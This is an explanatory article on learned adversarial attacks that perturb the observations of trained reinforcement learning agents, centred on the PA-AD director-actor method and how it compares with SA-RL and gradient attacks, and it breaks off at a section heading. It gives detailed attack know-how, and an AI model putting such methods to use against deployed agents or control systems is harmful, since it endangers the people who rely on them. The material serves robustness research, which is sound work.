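# Learned attacks on image-based reinforcement learning agents by perturbing the policy instead of the pixels

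## What is an observation attack, and what would make one the strongest possible?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Atari video games from the screen image alone and agents that make simulated robots walk. An observation attack targets an agent that has already been trained. The attacker slightly alters the images or sensor readings the agent receives, but not the game or simulation itself, so that the agent acts on false information about its situation.

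The attacker can itself be a reinforcement learning agent that learns from experience which alterations most reduce the victim's reward. This is hard with images, because the attacker has to choose tens of thousands of pixel values at every step. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed PA-AD, an attack that avoids this problem. It learns only which way to push the victim's choice of action, and a gradient computation then finds the pixel changes to produce that push.

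### The agent and its input

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

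An agent's policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. In Pong, when the ball is high on the screen, a good policy might give "up" a probability of 0.9 and split the rest among the other moves. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value V(s) of a policy is its average return from state s. The Q value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

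Sun and colleagues attacked two kinds of Atari agent. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q value for each action and deterministically takes the action with the highest value. An advantage actor-critic (A2C) agent outputs a probability for each action and draws an action at random according to those probabilities.

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 colour pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN, gives the network an 84 × 84 grey version of the screen, with the last four frames stacked. The stacking matters because one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The Atari agents in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still take an 84 × 84 × 4 input and choose among the console's full set of 18 actions. An Atari policy of this kind therefore maps 28,224 brightness values, usually between 0 and 1, to at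 most 18 action probabilities. Work on attacks generally treats the stack of frames as the state s.

### What the attacker may do

In an observation attack, the attacker replaces the true state s with an altered observation s̃. The victim draws its action from π(a | s̃), but the game applies that action to s. In Pong, for example, altering the image does not move the ball. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized this setting. It opens with an example of sensor error without an attacker, in which a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. An observation attack is the worst case of this kind of error.

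Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could show the victim a different game. The usual limit is a budget ε, the most that any pixel may change at one step: |s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. This is called a bound in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker gets the same budget at every step, and unused budget does not carry over.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents on four Atari games and found that ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change that small disappears when the picture is rounded back to 8 bits. Nobody could see it on a screen, but the attacker must change the numbers after the software has converted the image, just before they enter the network. An attacker who could only change the stored 8-bit picture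 would need a larger budget. The same caution applies to the Atari budgets of Sun and colleagues, which range from 0.0002 to 0.005, all but one of them below a single grey level.

The attacker in their setting has white-box access, meaning it knows the victim's network and can compute gradients through it. It does not know the game's transition rule and cannot interfere with the game directly, but it can observe the states, actions and rewards. The victim's policy stays fixed. A black-box attacker, which has no access to the network, can instead train a similar agent, compute the alterations on that agent and use them against the victim. Huang and colleagues found that these alterations often still work, but less strongly.

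### Finding a harmful change with gradients

The basic tools come from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Take a loss L that is high when the network answers wrongly, compute its gradient with respect to the input, and move every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

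x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Their explanation is that many small effects add up. Suppose the output depends roughly linearly on n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign then changes the output by εmn. This effect grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. For an Atari stack and ε = 0.001, εn is about 28, so the invisible change affects the output as much as switching 28 typical pixels from black to white. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions cancel on average.

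FGSM takes a single step and relies on the linear approximation holding over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around one image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-only attacks would seldom do much better. PGD has remained the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

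Both methods can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack tries to make the network give any answer other than its current one. A targeted attack tries to produce a specific answer, t, by lowering the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct answer: x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

A policy has no correct label for an attack to move it away from. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent usually picks well, and used its most probable action as the label. The DQN needed another adjustment because it picks the action with the highest Q value. A tiny change of input almost never changes that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore turned the Q values into probabilities with a softmax, a smooth function that gives higher values a larger share, and took gradients through that. The agent still picked the action with the highest Q value.

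### Attacks that treat each step separately

What remains is to decide what the altered observation should achieve. Sun and colleagues compare their method with several hand-designed answers:

- MinBest, the attack of Huang and colleagues, makes the victim's best action as improbable as possible.
- MinBest with momentum has the same goal but takes several gradient steps, each of which carries over part of the previous one.
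- MinQ steers the victim to the action with the lowest Q value, as the victim's own Q network estimates it. It does not apply to A2C agents, which have no such network.
- MaxDiff, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, moves the victim's action distribution as far as possible from the original.

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that supports MaxDiff. The value a victim can lose is at most a constant times the largest shift in its action probabilities that an in-budget alteration can cause. Because this is only an upper bound, a large shift makes a large loss possible but does not guarantee one.

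All four solve a fresh problem at every step and take no account of where the victim will be at the next. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic, and they constructed small MDPs in which each can miss the worst outcome. One of these has just two decisions. In story form, the victim stands in a first room and can either leave, which ends the game with 5 points, or go on to a second room. There a good lever pays 10 points and a bad lever pays nothing. Say that the victim goes on with probability 0.6 and, once in the second room, pulls the good lever with probability 0.6. The attacker can move either probability by up to 0.3. (The numbers are only an illustration, but they satisfy the conditions of the proof.)

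Going on is the victim's best action because it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, while leaving is worth 5. MinBest therefore makes the victim less likely to go on, and then less likely to pull the good lever. An attacker that plans ahead makes the victim more likely to go on from the first room.

| Attack | Chance of going on | Chance of the good lever | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
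| MinBest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Planned | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Under attack, the second room is worth only 3 points, less than the victim would get by leaving, so the attacker gains by sending the victim in. MinBest keeps the victim out of that room, where the attack can do the most damage.

MinQ makes the same mistake here because the Q values describe a victim that nobody will disturb later. According to those values, going on is still worth 6 points and leaving is the worse choice, so MinQ pushes the victim towards the exit. MaxDiff fails for a different reason. If distance is measured by the size of the shift, its objective rates a shift of 0.3 upwards and a shift of 0.3 downwards equally, so it may even push the victim towards the good lever.

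Hand-designed attacks take little compute and often do a great deal of harm in practice. But a more harmful attack may exist within the same budget, so they don't show how badly an agent could fail.

### The strongest attack is itself a policy

An attack is the strongest if no other attack within the budget leaves the victim with a lower value from any state. For a fixed victim, such an attack always exists, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is the optimal policy of another MDP.

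In this second MDP the attacker is the agent. The states are those of the original game. The attacker's action is the altered observation s̃ that it shows the victim, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Since the victim's policy never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as one more part of its surroundings: the attacker shows s̃, the victim responds with action a with probability π(a | s̃), and the game moves on by its usual rule. Write W(s) for the value left to the victim under the strongest attack. It satisfies

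W(s) = min over s̃ within budget of Σₐ π(a | s̃) · [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)]

Hand-designed attacks lack the W on the right-hand side, which values each next state on the assumption that the attack continues there. In the two-room game (with no discounting), W is 3 in the second room and leaving is worth 5, so the minimum in the first room is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, which is the value for the planned attack in the table.

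Solving this equation directly requires the transition rule, which the attacker does not have, and a state space small enough to enumerate. But the attacker's problem is an MDP, which reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the attacker as a neural network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Sun and colleagues later named the method SA-RL. At each step, the attacker's network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, with one number for every number in the observation. The method adds this to the state, brings the result back within the budget and passes it to the victim. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. The method needs no gradients from the victim, so it works as a black-box attack.

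The guarantee applies to the MDP but not to the trained network, which may fall short of the best policy because its training experience is limited. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their learned attackers.

Their first demonstration used no neural network. An agent with an exactly computed policy crosses a small grid to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker may report the agent's position as any neighbouring cell. The optimal attacker repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. The weakness in this case lies in the agent's policy, since there are no network errors to exploit.

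Planning clearly strengthened attacks on simulated walking robots. Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack that is a form of MinQ with a separately learned Q function, could bring the robots almost to a halt, while SA-RL made them run backwards. Sun and colleagues later measured both attacks on Ant, a four-legged robot, with the same budget, and found that the average score fell from 5,687 without an attack to 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under SA-RL. At each step, the SA-RL attacker had to choose a value for each of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation, compared with 28,224 for a stack of Atari frames.

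## Why does an attacker that learns to choose pixels directly fail on images?

On Atari, SA-RL has to choose 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 111 on Ant. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it did little more harm on Atari than random noise. The victim only chooses among at most 18 actions, so the attacker has far more to choose at each step than the victim it is trying to influence.

A small budget narrows the range of each number, but the attacker still has to choose all 28,224.

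An attacker that chooses pixels directly also needs a larger network, though this is a less serious difficulty than finding out what all its outputs should be. Sun and colleagues used networks whose last hidden layer has 512 units. If every hidden unit connects to every output, an output layer for the whole stack of frames needs 512 × 28,224 weights, or about 14.5 million, while one for 18 actions needs 9,216. The larger layer takes more memory and more computation at each update, but networks of that size are common. The difference in training time was modest on Ant, where five million steps took 4.88 hours with SA-RL and 3.76 hours with PA-AD.

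### Random changes barely move the victim

An untrained SA-RL attacker has no information about which pixels matter. It samples each perturbation from a distribution defined by its network, so at first it behaves much like a random attacker, as Sun and colleagues point out. It can improve only if some of these perturbations do noticeably more harm than others.

A rough calculation illustrates why this seldom happens on images. (It is a simplified model, not a measurement of a real agent.) Let f(s) be the victim's preference for "up" over "down", meaning the difference between the two scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the D numbers in the observation. For a small perturbation δ,

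f(s + δ) ≈ f(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Dδ_D

An FGSM step makes all the terms add up, which gives the largest possible shift, ε(|g₁| + … + |g_D|), written ε‖g‖₁. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is zero and its typical size is ε√(g₁² + … + g_D²), written ε‖g‖₂. When the entries of g look like draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the best shift exceeds the typical random shift by a factor of

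‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ ≈ √(2D/π)

| Observation | Numbers (D) | Best shift ÷ typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot | 11 | 2.6 |
| Ant | 111 | 8.4 |
| One Atari frame | 7,056 | 67 |
| Stack of four Atari frames | 28,224 | 134 |

Suppose the victim picks "up" with probability 0.9 and "down" with probability 0.1. If the best perturbation within the budget lowers the preference for "up" by 4, the probability of "up" falls to 0.14. A typical random perturbation shifts the preference by only 4/134, or 0.03, which leaves the probability at about 0.897 or 0.903. The attacker would have to repeat one such perturbation in the same state about 12,000 times before its effect on the victim's actions was as large as the sampling error. A DQN victim would not change its action unless its scores for the two actions were almost tied. In both cases the reward is nearly the same as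 without an attack, so the attacker has almost nothing to learn from.

In this model, a random pattern has less than a 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰ chance of achieving even half of the best shift, so an attacker can't rely on finding a strong perturbation by luck. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the main weakness of Atari agents comes from errors in their networks. If so, a harmful perturbation is a fine-grained pattern that fits one particular network, and random search is bad at finding such patterns.

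The factor of 134 depends on the gradient being spread over the whole image. If only one pixel value in a hundred affected the preference, the factor would be about 13. It cannot exceed √D, which is 168 here.

Work on image classifiers supports the general pattern. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, to change a linear classifier's label, random noise must be larger than the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor that grows as √D. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries curve only slightly. Both papers measure a perturbation by its overall length, not by its largest pixel change. In the experiments in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random perturbations changed a label only after many tries and only when they were much larger than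 the smallest adversarial perturbation.

The evidence for Atari agents is more mixed. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) compared random noise with gradient attacks of the same size, over five episodes each. One Pong agent scored 20.6 without an attack, 20.7 under random noise and −18.5 under a one-step gradient attack. An A2C agent playing the shooting game BeamRider scored about 15,200 without an attack and 14,900 under random noise, but less than 600 under every gradient attack. Yet random noise of the same size cut a DQN agent's score on BeamRider from 2,252 to 976. Even when random noise lowers the score, an attacker can learn only if some random perturbations hurt more than others, and the average scores don't show whether they do.

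### One reward for 28,224 choices

Suppose that the random perturbations do affect the reward. The attacker then has to work out which of its 28,224 choices made the difference.

Sun and colleagues trained their Atari attackers with ACKTR, a policy-gradient algorithm. Such algorithms make an action more likely when the return that follows is better than usual. If the policy draws each of its outputs independently, the update is a sum with one term per output, and every term contains the same return, as Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) show in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*. The return therefore doesn't show which outputs helped, and an unhelpful change to one pixel is still reinforced if the changes to the other pixels lead to a better return than usual.

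The same simplified model can be used to estimate roughly how large this noise is, assuming that the attacker's reward is exactly the shift in preference and arrives immediately. The attacker can estimate the effect of pixel i by multiplying the reward by the sign of that pixel's change and dividing by ε. The result is gᵢ plus the contributions of all the other pixels, which act as noise. This noise is about √D, or 168, times as large as a typical gᵢ. Averaging over N trials shrinks it by a factor of √N, so the attacker needs about 28,224 trials in the same state before a typical pixel's signal matches the noise, compared with 111 on Ant.

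The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. In this model, about 280 trials are enough to find a pattern that produces a tenth of the largest possible shift, which is 13 times the shift from a typical random pattern. Learning is harder in a real game. The reward may come many steps later, and it also depends on the game's randomness and on everything the attacker does in between. The best pattern also differs from screen to screen. A network can apply what it learns from one screen to similar ones, but it is hard to predict how much this helps.

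Wu and colleagues used a toy task that more or less isolates the effect of the number of outputs. The task has a single state, and the agent has to match a fixed list of numbers for a reward that falls as the squared error grows. A standard policy-gradient method took about 46 iterations with 12 numbers, 150 with 100, 304 with 400 and 672 with 2,000, even though the larger tasks stopped at a somewhat looser error per number. Learning became much slower but still worked. Their remedy, which estimates for each output how well the others did and subtracts that from the return, cut the iterations by about 11 per cent at 2,000 numbers.

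The available theory supports this. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) studies methods that try random actions without using the gradient of the reward with respect to those actions. For a fixed accuracy, its bound on the number of samples grows as p²H⁴, where p is the number of values in an action and H is the length of the task. An attacker that changes each input value directly has p = 111 on Ant and p = 28,224 on Atari, so p² is about 65,000 times larger on Atari. An attacker could instead try random changes to its network's weights. The bound for that approach does not depend on H, but it grows with the square of the number of weights, and the output layer alone would have 14.5 million.

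Learning from sampled rewards is known to be noisy. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes the basic estimator behind policy gradients as widely applicable and correct on average, but prone to high variance.

### What "intractable" means here

Sun and colleagues write that learning the perturbation directly becomes "computationally intractable" on images. They base this on their own experiments and on the general tendency for learning to take more samples and computation as the sets of states and actions grow. They do not prove that no efficient algorithm exists, although the term often implies such a proof in computer science. In their experiments, SA-RL trained for as many frames as PA-AD, 5 million against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims, and did not converge to a good attack. A longer run, a different algorithm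 or a network better suited to producing images might have succeeded.

The upper bound of Vemula and colleagues gives a number of samples that is sufficient under their assumptions, but it does not show that every method needs that many. They noted in 2019 that lower bounds for this kind of search were still an open problem.

The direct evidence of failure also comes mainly from one group. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL only on simulated robots, whose observations had between 11 and 111 numbers. Qiaoben and colleagues considered learned attackers inefficient on Atari, where they put the size of the state at more than 6,000 numbers, so they left them out of their Atari experiments and did not measure the failure themselves. The size of the observation may not be the only obstacle, since SA-RL also fell well short of the best attack on MountainCar, whose state has just two numbers.

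SA-RL therefore failed on images for a practical reason, which is that the training researchers gave it was not enough to find the strong attacks that exist within the budget.

### Many outputs or too little feedback?

SA-RL on images has to learn a very large output from very sparse feedback. A network can learn to produce a whole perturbed image if it gets better feedback, so the size of the output does not by itself explain the failure.

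In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a network to perturb pixels directly in Pong. The network takes the 84 × 84 × 4 stack of frames and outputs a perturbation of the same size. They chose a new goal for the victim, hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line, and the trained network steered victims towards it. To train the network, they placed it in front of the victim's DQN and treated the two as a single DQN that earns a reward for reaching that goal. They updated only the perturbation network's weights.

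The reward in this set-up is still a single number per step. Q-learning, the method that trains a DQN, uses it to compute an error in the value of the action that the victim took. The gradient of that error passes backwards through the victim's network to the pixels, and then into the perturbation network. This gives each of the 28,224 outputs its own direction of improvement, which the attacker would otherwise have to guess from thousands of random trials. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both ways of learning: the score-function method, which weights random samples by their results, and the pathwise method, which differentiates through the function itself.

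The comparison with SA-RL is not controlled, because Tretschk and colleagues attacked agents in one game, had a different goal and limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. They also warn that the training may take more computation than many attackers have. Still, their result makes it unlikely that SA-RL fails because of the number of outputs alone. The more plausible cause is the combination of many outputs with feedback that does not distinguish between them.

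SA-RL gets this poor feedback because it treats the victim as a black box. An attacker without access to the victim's network may have no better option, but a white-box attacker can compute the gradient. If it chooses to make "up" less likely, for instance, one backward pass through the victim's network gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The attacker still has to learn from rewards whether making "up" less likely will reduce the victim's score later, but its choice now involves at most 18 actions.

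## How do the director and the actor divide the work?

Sun and colleagues call the learned part of PA-AD the director and the gradient computation the actor. The director is a neural network that takes the screen as input and chooses how the victim's action probabilities should shift. The actor needs no training. It looks for an altered observation that produces the shift within the budget. (The name has nothing to do with actor-critic learning, where the actor is the network that picks the actions.)

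The actor computes how pixel changes affect the victim's action probabilities, and the director learns how changes in those probabilities affect the victim's reward. The work is divided this way because the attacker knows the victim's network but has to learn how the game responds. Sun and colleagues point out that the effect of a pixel change on the reward depends on both the network and the game, while the effect of a given change in action probabilities depends only on the game.

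### One step of the attack

At each step of the game, the following happens:

1. The director reads the true state s.
2. It draws a choice â from its own policy ν(â | s). In Pong, the choice might amount to "more down, less up".
3. The actor takes s and â and computes an altered observation s̃ = g(â, s) within the budget.
4. The victim receives s̃ and draws an action a from π(a | s̃).
5. The game applies a to the true state, moves to s′ and pays the victim a reward r.
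6. The director stores the record (s, â, −r, s′) and updates its policy.

The stored record contains neither the altered image nor the victim's action, so the director cannot see directly whether the actor achieved the shift. If no change within the budget can make the victim move down on some screen, choosing "down" there does the victim little harm, and the director learns from the rewards to prefer another choice.

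Any reinforcement learning algorithm can update the director. For the Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues gave the director the same network architecture as the A2C victim. After training, the attacker runs the director's network once per time step and then computes a gradient through the victim's network. A single gradient step takes little computation, and an actor that takes 30 gradient steps needs about 30 times as much.

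PA-AD can harm the victim before the director has learned anything. An untrained director picks directions roughly at random, but the actor still pushes the victim's policy as far as it can in each one. Sun and colleagues compare this early phase to MaxDiff. On the simulated robot Ant, the victim's score was already well below normal when PA-AD's training began.

### The director's decision problem

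The actor and the victim both stay fixed while the director learns. The director can therefore treat the actor, the victim and the game as one environment, in the same way that SA-RL treats the victim and the game as one. Sun and colleagues call the resulting decision problem the Policy Adversary MDP, or PAMDP. It has these parts:

- The states are the true states of the original game.
- The actions are the director's choices â, which take a different form for random and deterministic victims.
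- The transition rule is P̂(s′ | s, â) = Σₐ π(a | g(â, s)) · P(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is R̂(s, â) = −Σₐ π(a | g(â, s)) · R(s, a).
- The discount factor γ is that of the original game.

Both formulas average over the actions the victim might take after seeing the altered observation g(â, s). Evaluating them would require the game's transition rule, but the director does not need to, because each step of play gives it one sample of the next state and one of the reward.

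The two-room game described earlier shows what there is to learn. The victim has two actions in each room, so the director has only two directions to choose from: it can raise the probability of one action or of the other. The actor can shift either probability by up to 0.3. The director's four possible plans leave the victim with these average scores:

| First room: push towards | Second room: push towards | Victim's average points |
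|---|---|---|
| Going on | Bad lever | 3.2 |
| Leaving | Bad lever | 4.4 |
| Leaving | Good lever | 6.2 |
| Going on | Good lever | 8.6 |

At the start, the director picks a lever at random, so the second room is worth 6 points to the victim on average. Pushing the victim towards the exit then looks better, because it leaves the victim with 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 for pushing it onwards. MinBest also pushes it towards the exit. Once the director has learned to push towards the bad lever, the second room is worth only 3 points. Pushing the victim onwards now leaves it with 3.2 points, compared with 4.4 for pushing it towards the exit, so the director switches to pushing it onwards in the first room.

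The PAMDP has as many states as SA-RL's decision problem, and the director still has to process a stack of four frames, as the victim's network does. Only the action set is smaller, but SA-RL's large action set is what made it so hard to train on images. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, together with an actor that solves its own problem exactly, is a strongest possible attack, so the smaller action set does not weaken the attack in principle.

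### Victims that choose at random

Against an A2C victim, the attacker can gain by shifting the action probabilities even if the most probable action stays the same. The director therefore outputs the direction of the shift as a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one per action. The numbers must sum to zero because the victim's probabilities always sum to 1.

The list specifies a direction but not a distance, so (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and (−1, 0, 1) both give the same instruction to move probability from the first action to the third. With 18 actions, the sum-to-zero rule leaves 17 free numbers, and ignoring distance leaves 16. With three actions, only one is left, so a single angle describes the direction.

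The director could instead have named the exact probabilities it wanted. But it would then have to know which probabilities the victim can be brought to within the budget, and this set is hard to compute. By specifying only a direction, it leaves the distance to the actor, which solves the following problem, called G in the paper. Here π(s) stands for the whole list of action probabilities in state s, and ‖·‖ for the length of a list (the square root of the sum of squares):

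maximize ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ over all s̃ within the budget,

subject to (π(s̃) − π(s)) · â = ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ ‖â‖

The dot product on the left equals the product of the lengths only if the two lists point in the same direction, so the condition allows only shifts along â. The actor takes the longest of these. Leaving the observation unaltered always satisfies the condition because both sides are then zero, so at worst the actor changes nothing.

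This condition is awkward for a gradient method. Most small changes to the image shift the probabilities at least slightly off the requested line, so nearly every step would break the rule. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a bonus for good alignment. Their actor maximizes

J(s̃) = ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos(π(s̃) − π(s), â)

The cosine similarity in the second term is 1 when the shift points along â, 0 when it is at right angles to â, and −1 when it points the opposite way. The number λ sets how much alignment matters relative to distance. Sun and colleagues set it to 1 for their main results.

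The relaxed actor can choose a shift that problem G forbids. Suppose the victim has three actions with probabilities π(s) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the director outputs (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Suppose also that the budget allows two altered observations, A and B:

| | Resulting probabilities | Shift | Length | Cosine | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 0.283 | 1 | 1.283 | 0.783 |
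| B | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1.207 | 0.957 |

Observation A does what the director asked. Observation B takes more probability away from the first action, but gives all of it to the second and none to the third. Problem G rules B out. The relaxed actor chooses A at λ = 1 and B at λ = 0.5, switching at about λ = 0.85.

Even λ = 1 does not always prevent this. If a third observation within the budget made the victim almost certain to take the second action, with probabilities close to (0, 1, 0), that observation's J would be about 1.309. The actor would choose it over A, although the third action's probability falls from 0.1 to nearly zero. With a large enough λ, the actor would choose A again.

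The director can partly make up for such errors, since it learns from what happens after each choice. If asking for the third action keeps producing the second, the rewards will reflect that, and the director can try a different direction. But it can only choose among the shifts the actor delivers. If the relaxed actor never selects the most harmful shift for any direction, training the director for longer won't help. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the attack's strength changed little with λ.

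### Victims that always take their top action

A deterministic victim, such as a DQN agent, always takes its top-ranked action, so shifting its action probabilities has no effect unless the top action changes. Against such a victim, the director picks a target action and the actor tries to make the victim take it. The director therefore chooses from the same set of actions as the victim. If the actor always succeeded, the director would in effect be playing the game itself and trying to score as low as possible.

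As in the attack of Huang and colleagues, a softmax turns the DQN's Q values into probabilities, which keeps the actions in the same order. The actor's problem, G_D, is to maximize the margin of the target action over its strongest rival:

π(â | s̃) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | s̃)

In the example above, the third action starts with a margin of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. If the actor finds an observation that gives (0.35, 0.25, 0.40), the margin is 0.05 and the victim takes the third action. A larger margin would have the same effect. If the best the actor can find is (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), the margin is −0.05 and the victim takes the first action, as it would have without an attack.

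According to the paper, a deterministic victim needs no relaxation, because the actor can work on the margin directly. The paper also allows a simpler objective, the cross-entropy loss −log π(â | s̃), which only rewards a higher probability for the target action. Sun and colleagues used this loss against Atari agents that other groups had trained to resist attacks. It usually serves the same purpose as the margin objective, since a target with a probability above one half is certain to come first. Below one half, the two objectives can rank outcomes differently. Suppose the target is the third of three actions, and the victim's action probabilities could be either (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) or (0.56, 0.01, 0.43). The second has the lower cross-entropy loss because 0.43 is more than 0.40, but the victim still takes the first action. The first option, where the attack succeeds, does better on the margin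 objective.

With either objective, the actor only approximates the best solution. The basic version takes one FGSM step, and Sun and colleagues note that PGD could do better with more computation.

A side experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some idea of how often an actor can get its target action. They ran a 100-step PGD attack on a DQN agent for Pong, with a budget of 0.005 and a randomly chosen target other than the agent's own choice each time. The attack succeeded every time, while the same attack on an image classifier with a similar architecture succeeded only 15 per cent of the time. They suggest that the loss functions explain much of this difference. A classifier is trained to score the correct label far above the others, while a DQN only learns to estimate each action's value accurately. If two actions are worth nearly the same, their Q values will be close together, and a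 small change to the image can reverse their order.

This result shows that a thorough actor with a fairly generous budget can control a Pong agent almost completely. The actor may have less control in the main Pong experiment, where it took a single step and its budget against the DQN was 0.0002, 25 times smaller. Under these limits, it probably can't reach some targets on many screens, so the director has to learn, among other things, when each target is reachable.

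### Continuous actions

When the victim is a simulated robot, its action is a set of continuous values that control its joints, rather than a choice from a list. The director outputs a target action â, and the actor minimizes the distance ‖π(s̃) − â‖ between the victim's action and the target. If the actor can't make the victim take the exact target action, it gets as close as it can.

Some robot policies draw their actions from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The attacker can treat the mean of this curve as the victim's action and push it toward the target. Sun and colleagues also define a version that controls the spread. Its actor makes the victim's distribution resemble a narrow bell curve around the target, so the victim more reliably acts near the target.

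The reduction is smaller here than on Atari, because a robot's observation has far fewer numbers than a stack of frames. For tasks with many more action values than observation values, the director's problem would be larger than SA-RL's, and Sun and colleagues recommend SA-RL instead.

### Problems in the printed algorithm

The paper's pseudocode for the FGSM version contains what is almost certainly a misprint. It first tells the actor to compute the gradient of its objective with respect to the perturbation δ. The next line then sets the altered observation to

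s̃ = s + ε · sign(δ)

This formula uses the sign of the perturbation itself, so it changes nothing if δ starts at zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so the line should read s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇J), with the margin objective in place of J for a deterministic victim.

Correcting the line leaves another problem for victims that choose at random. The pseudocode gives no starting value for δ, and the obvious choice, δ = 0, does not work. With δ = 0, the victim's probabilities have not changed, so the distance term in J is at its minimum of zero. It has a sharp point there, like the tip of a cone, and therefore no gradient. The cosine term is undefined because it uses the angle between â and a vector of zeros. The margin objective for deterministic victims avoids this problem because it doesn't measure the shift from the original probabilities.

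A small random change to the image before the gradient step would solve the zero-gradient problem. The MaxDiff attack of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem, since it also maximizes a distance from the original policy, and it adds random noise to the gradient at every step. At the first step the true gradient is zero, so the noise alone determines which way each pixel moves. From the second step on, the true gradient is normally nonzero.

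With a single FGSM step, the starting point also affects what the actor optimizes. Let r be the length of the shift that the initial noise has already caused in the victim's probabilities. The distance term's gradient with respect to the probabilities has the same size whatever r is, but the cosine term's gradient grows as 1/r, because a small change can turn a short shift through a large angle. If r is 0.01 and λ is 1, the cosine term's gradient is typically up to 100 times as large. FGSM then moves every pixel by the full budget in a direction that depends almost entirely on the cosine term, and changing λ from 1 to 0.5 makes hardly any difference. The choice between A and B in the earlier example therefore describes an actor that searches the whole budget thoroughly, not one that takes a single step from a tiny random start.

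The starting point matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the attack from the paper alone, because it is part of the actor, and the actor is part of the environment in which the director learns. A director trained with one actor may perform worse with another, because the same instruction can lead to a different action.

Later papers describe PA-AD differently. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe the two-part attack as Sun and colleagues designed it, with a learned direction followed by a computed observation. Others describe only the version with a target action. *SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on teams of agents, describes using PGD to find the perturbation for the target action, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026)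 describes a targeted FGSM step.

*CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn an internal model of their visual surroundings, uses the name "PA-AD" for a different method. In that method, a policy outputs the pixel perturbation δ directly, limits it to the budget and learns from the negated reward. There is no director, and the actor does not compute gradients through the victim. This is the SA-RL scheme, so a weak result for "PA-AD" in that comparison is not evidence against dividing the work between a director and an actor.

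### The need for access to the victim's network

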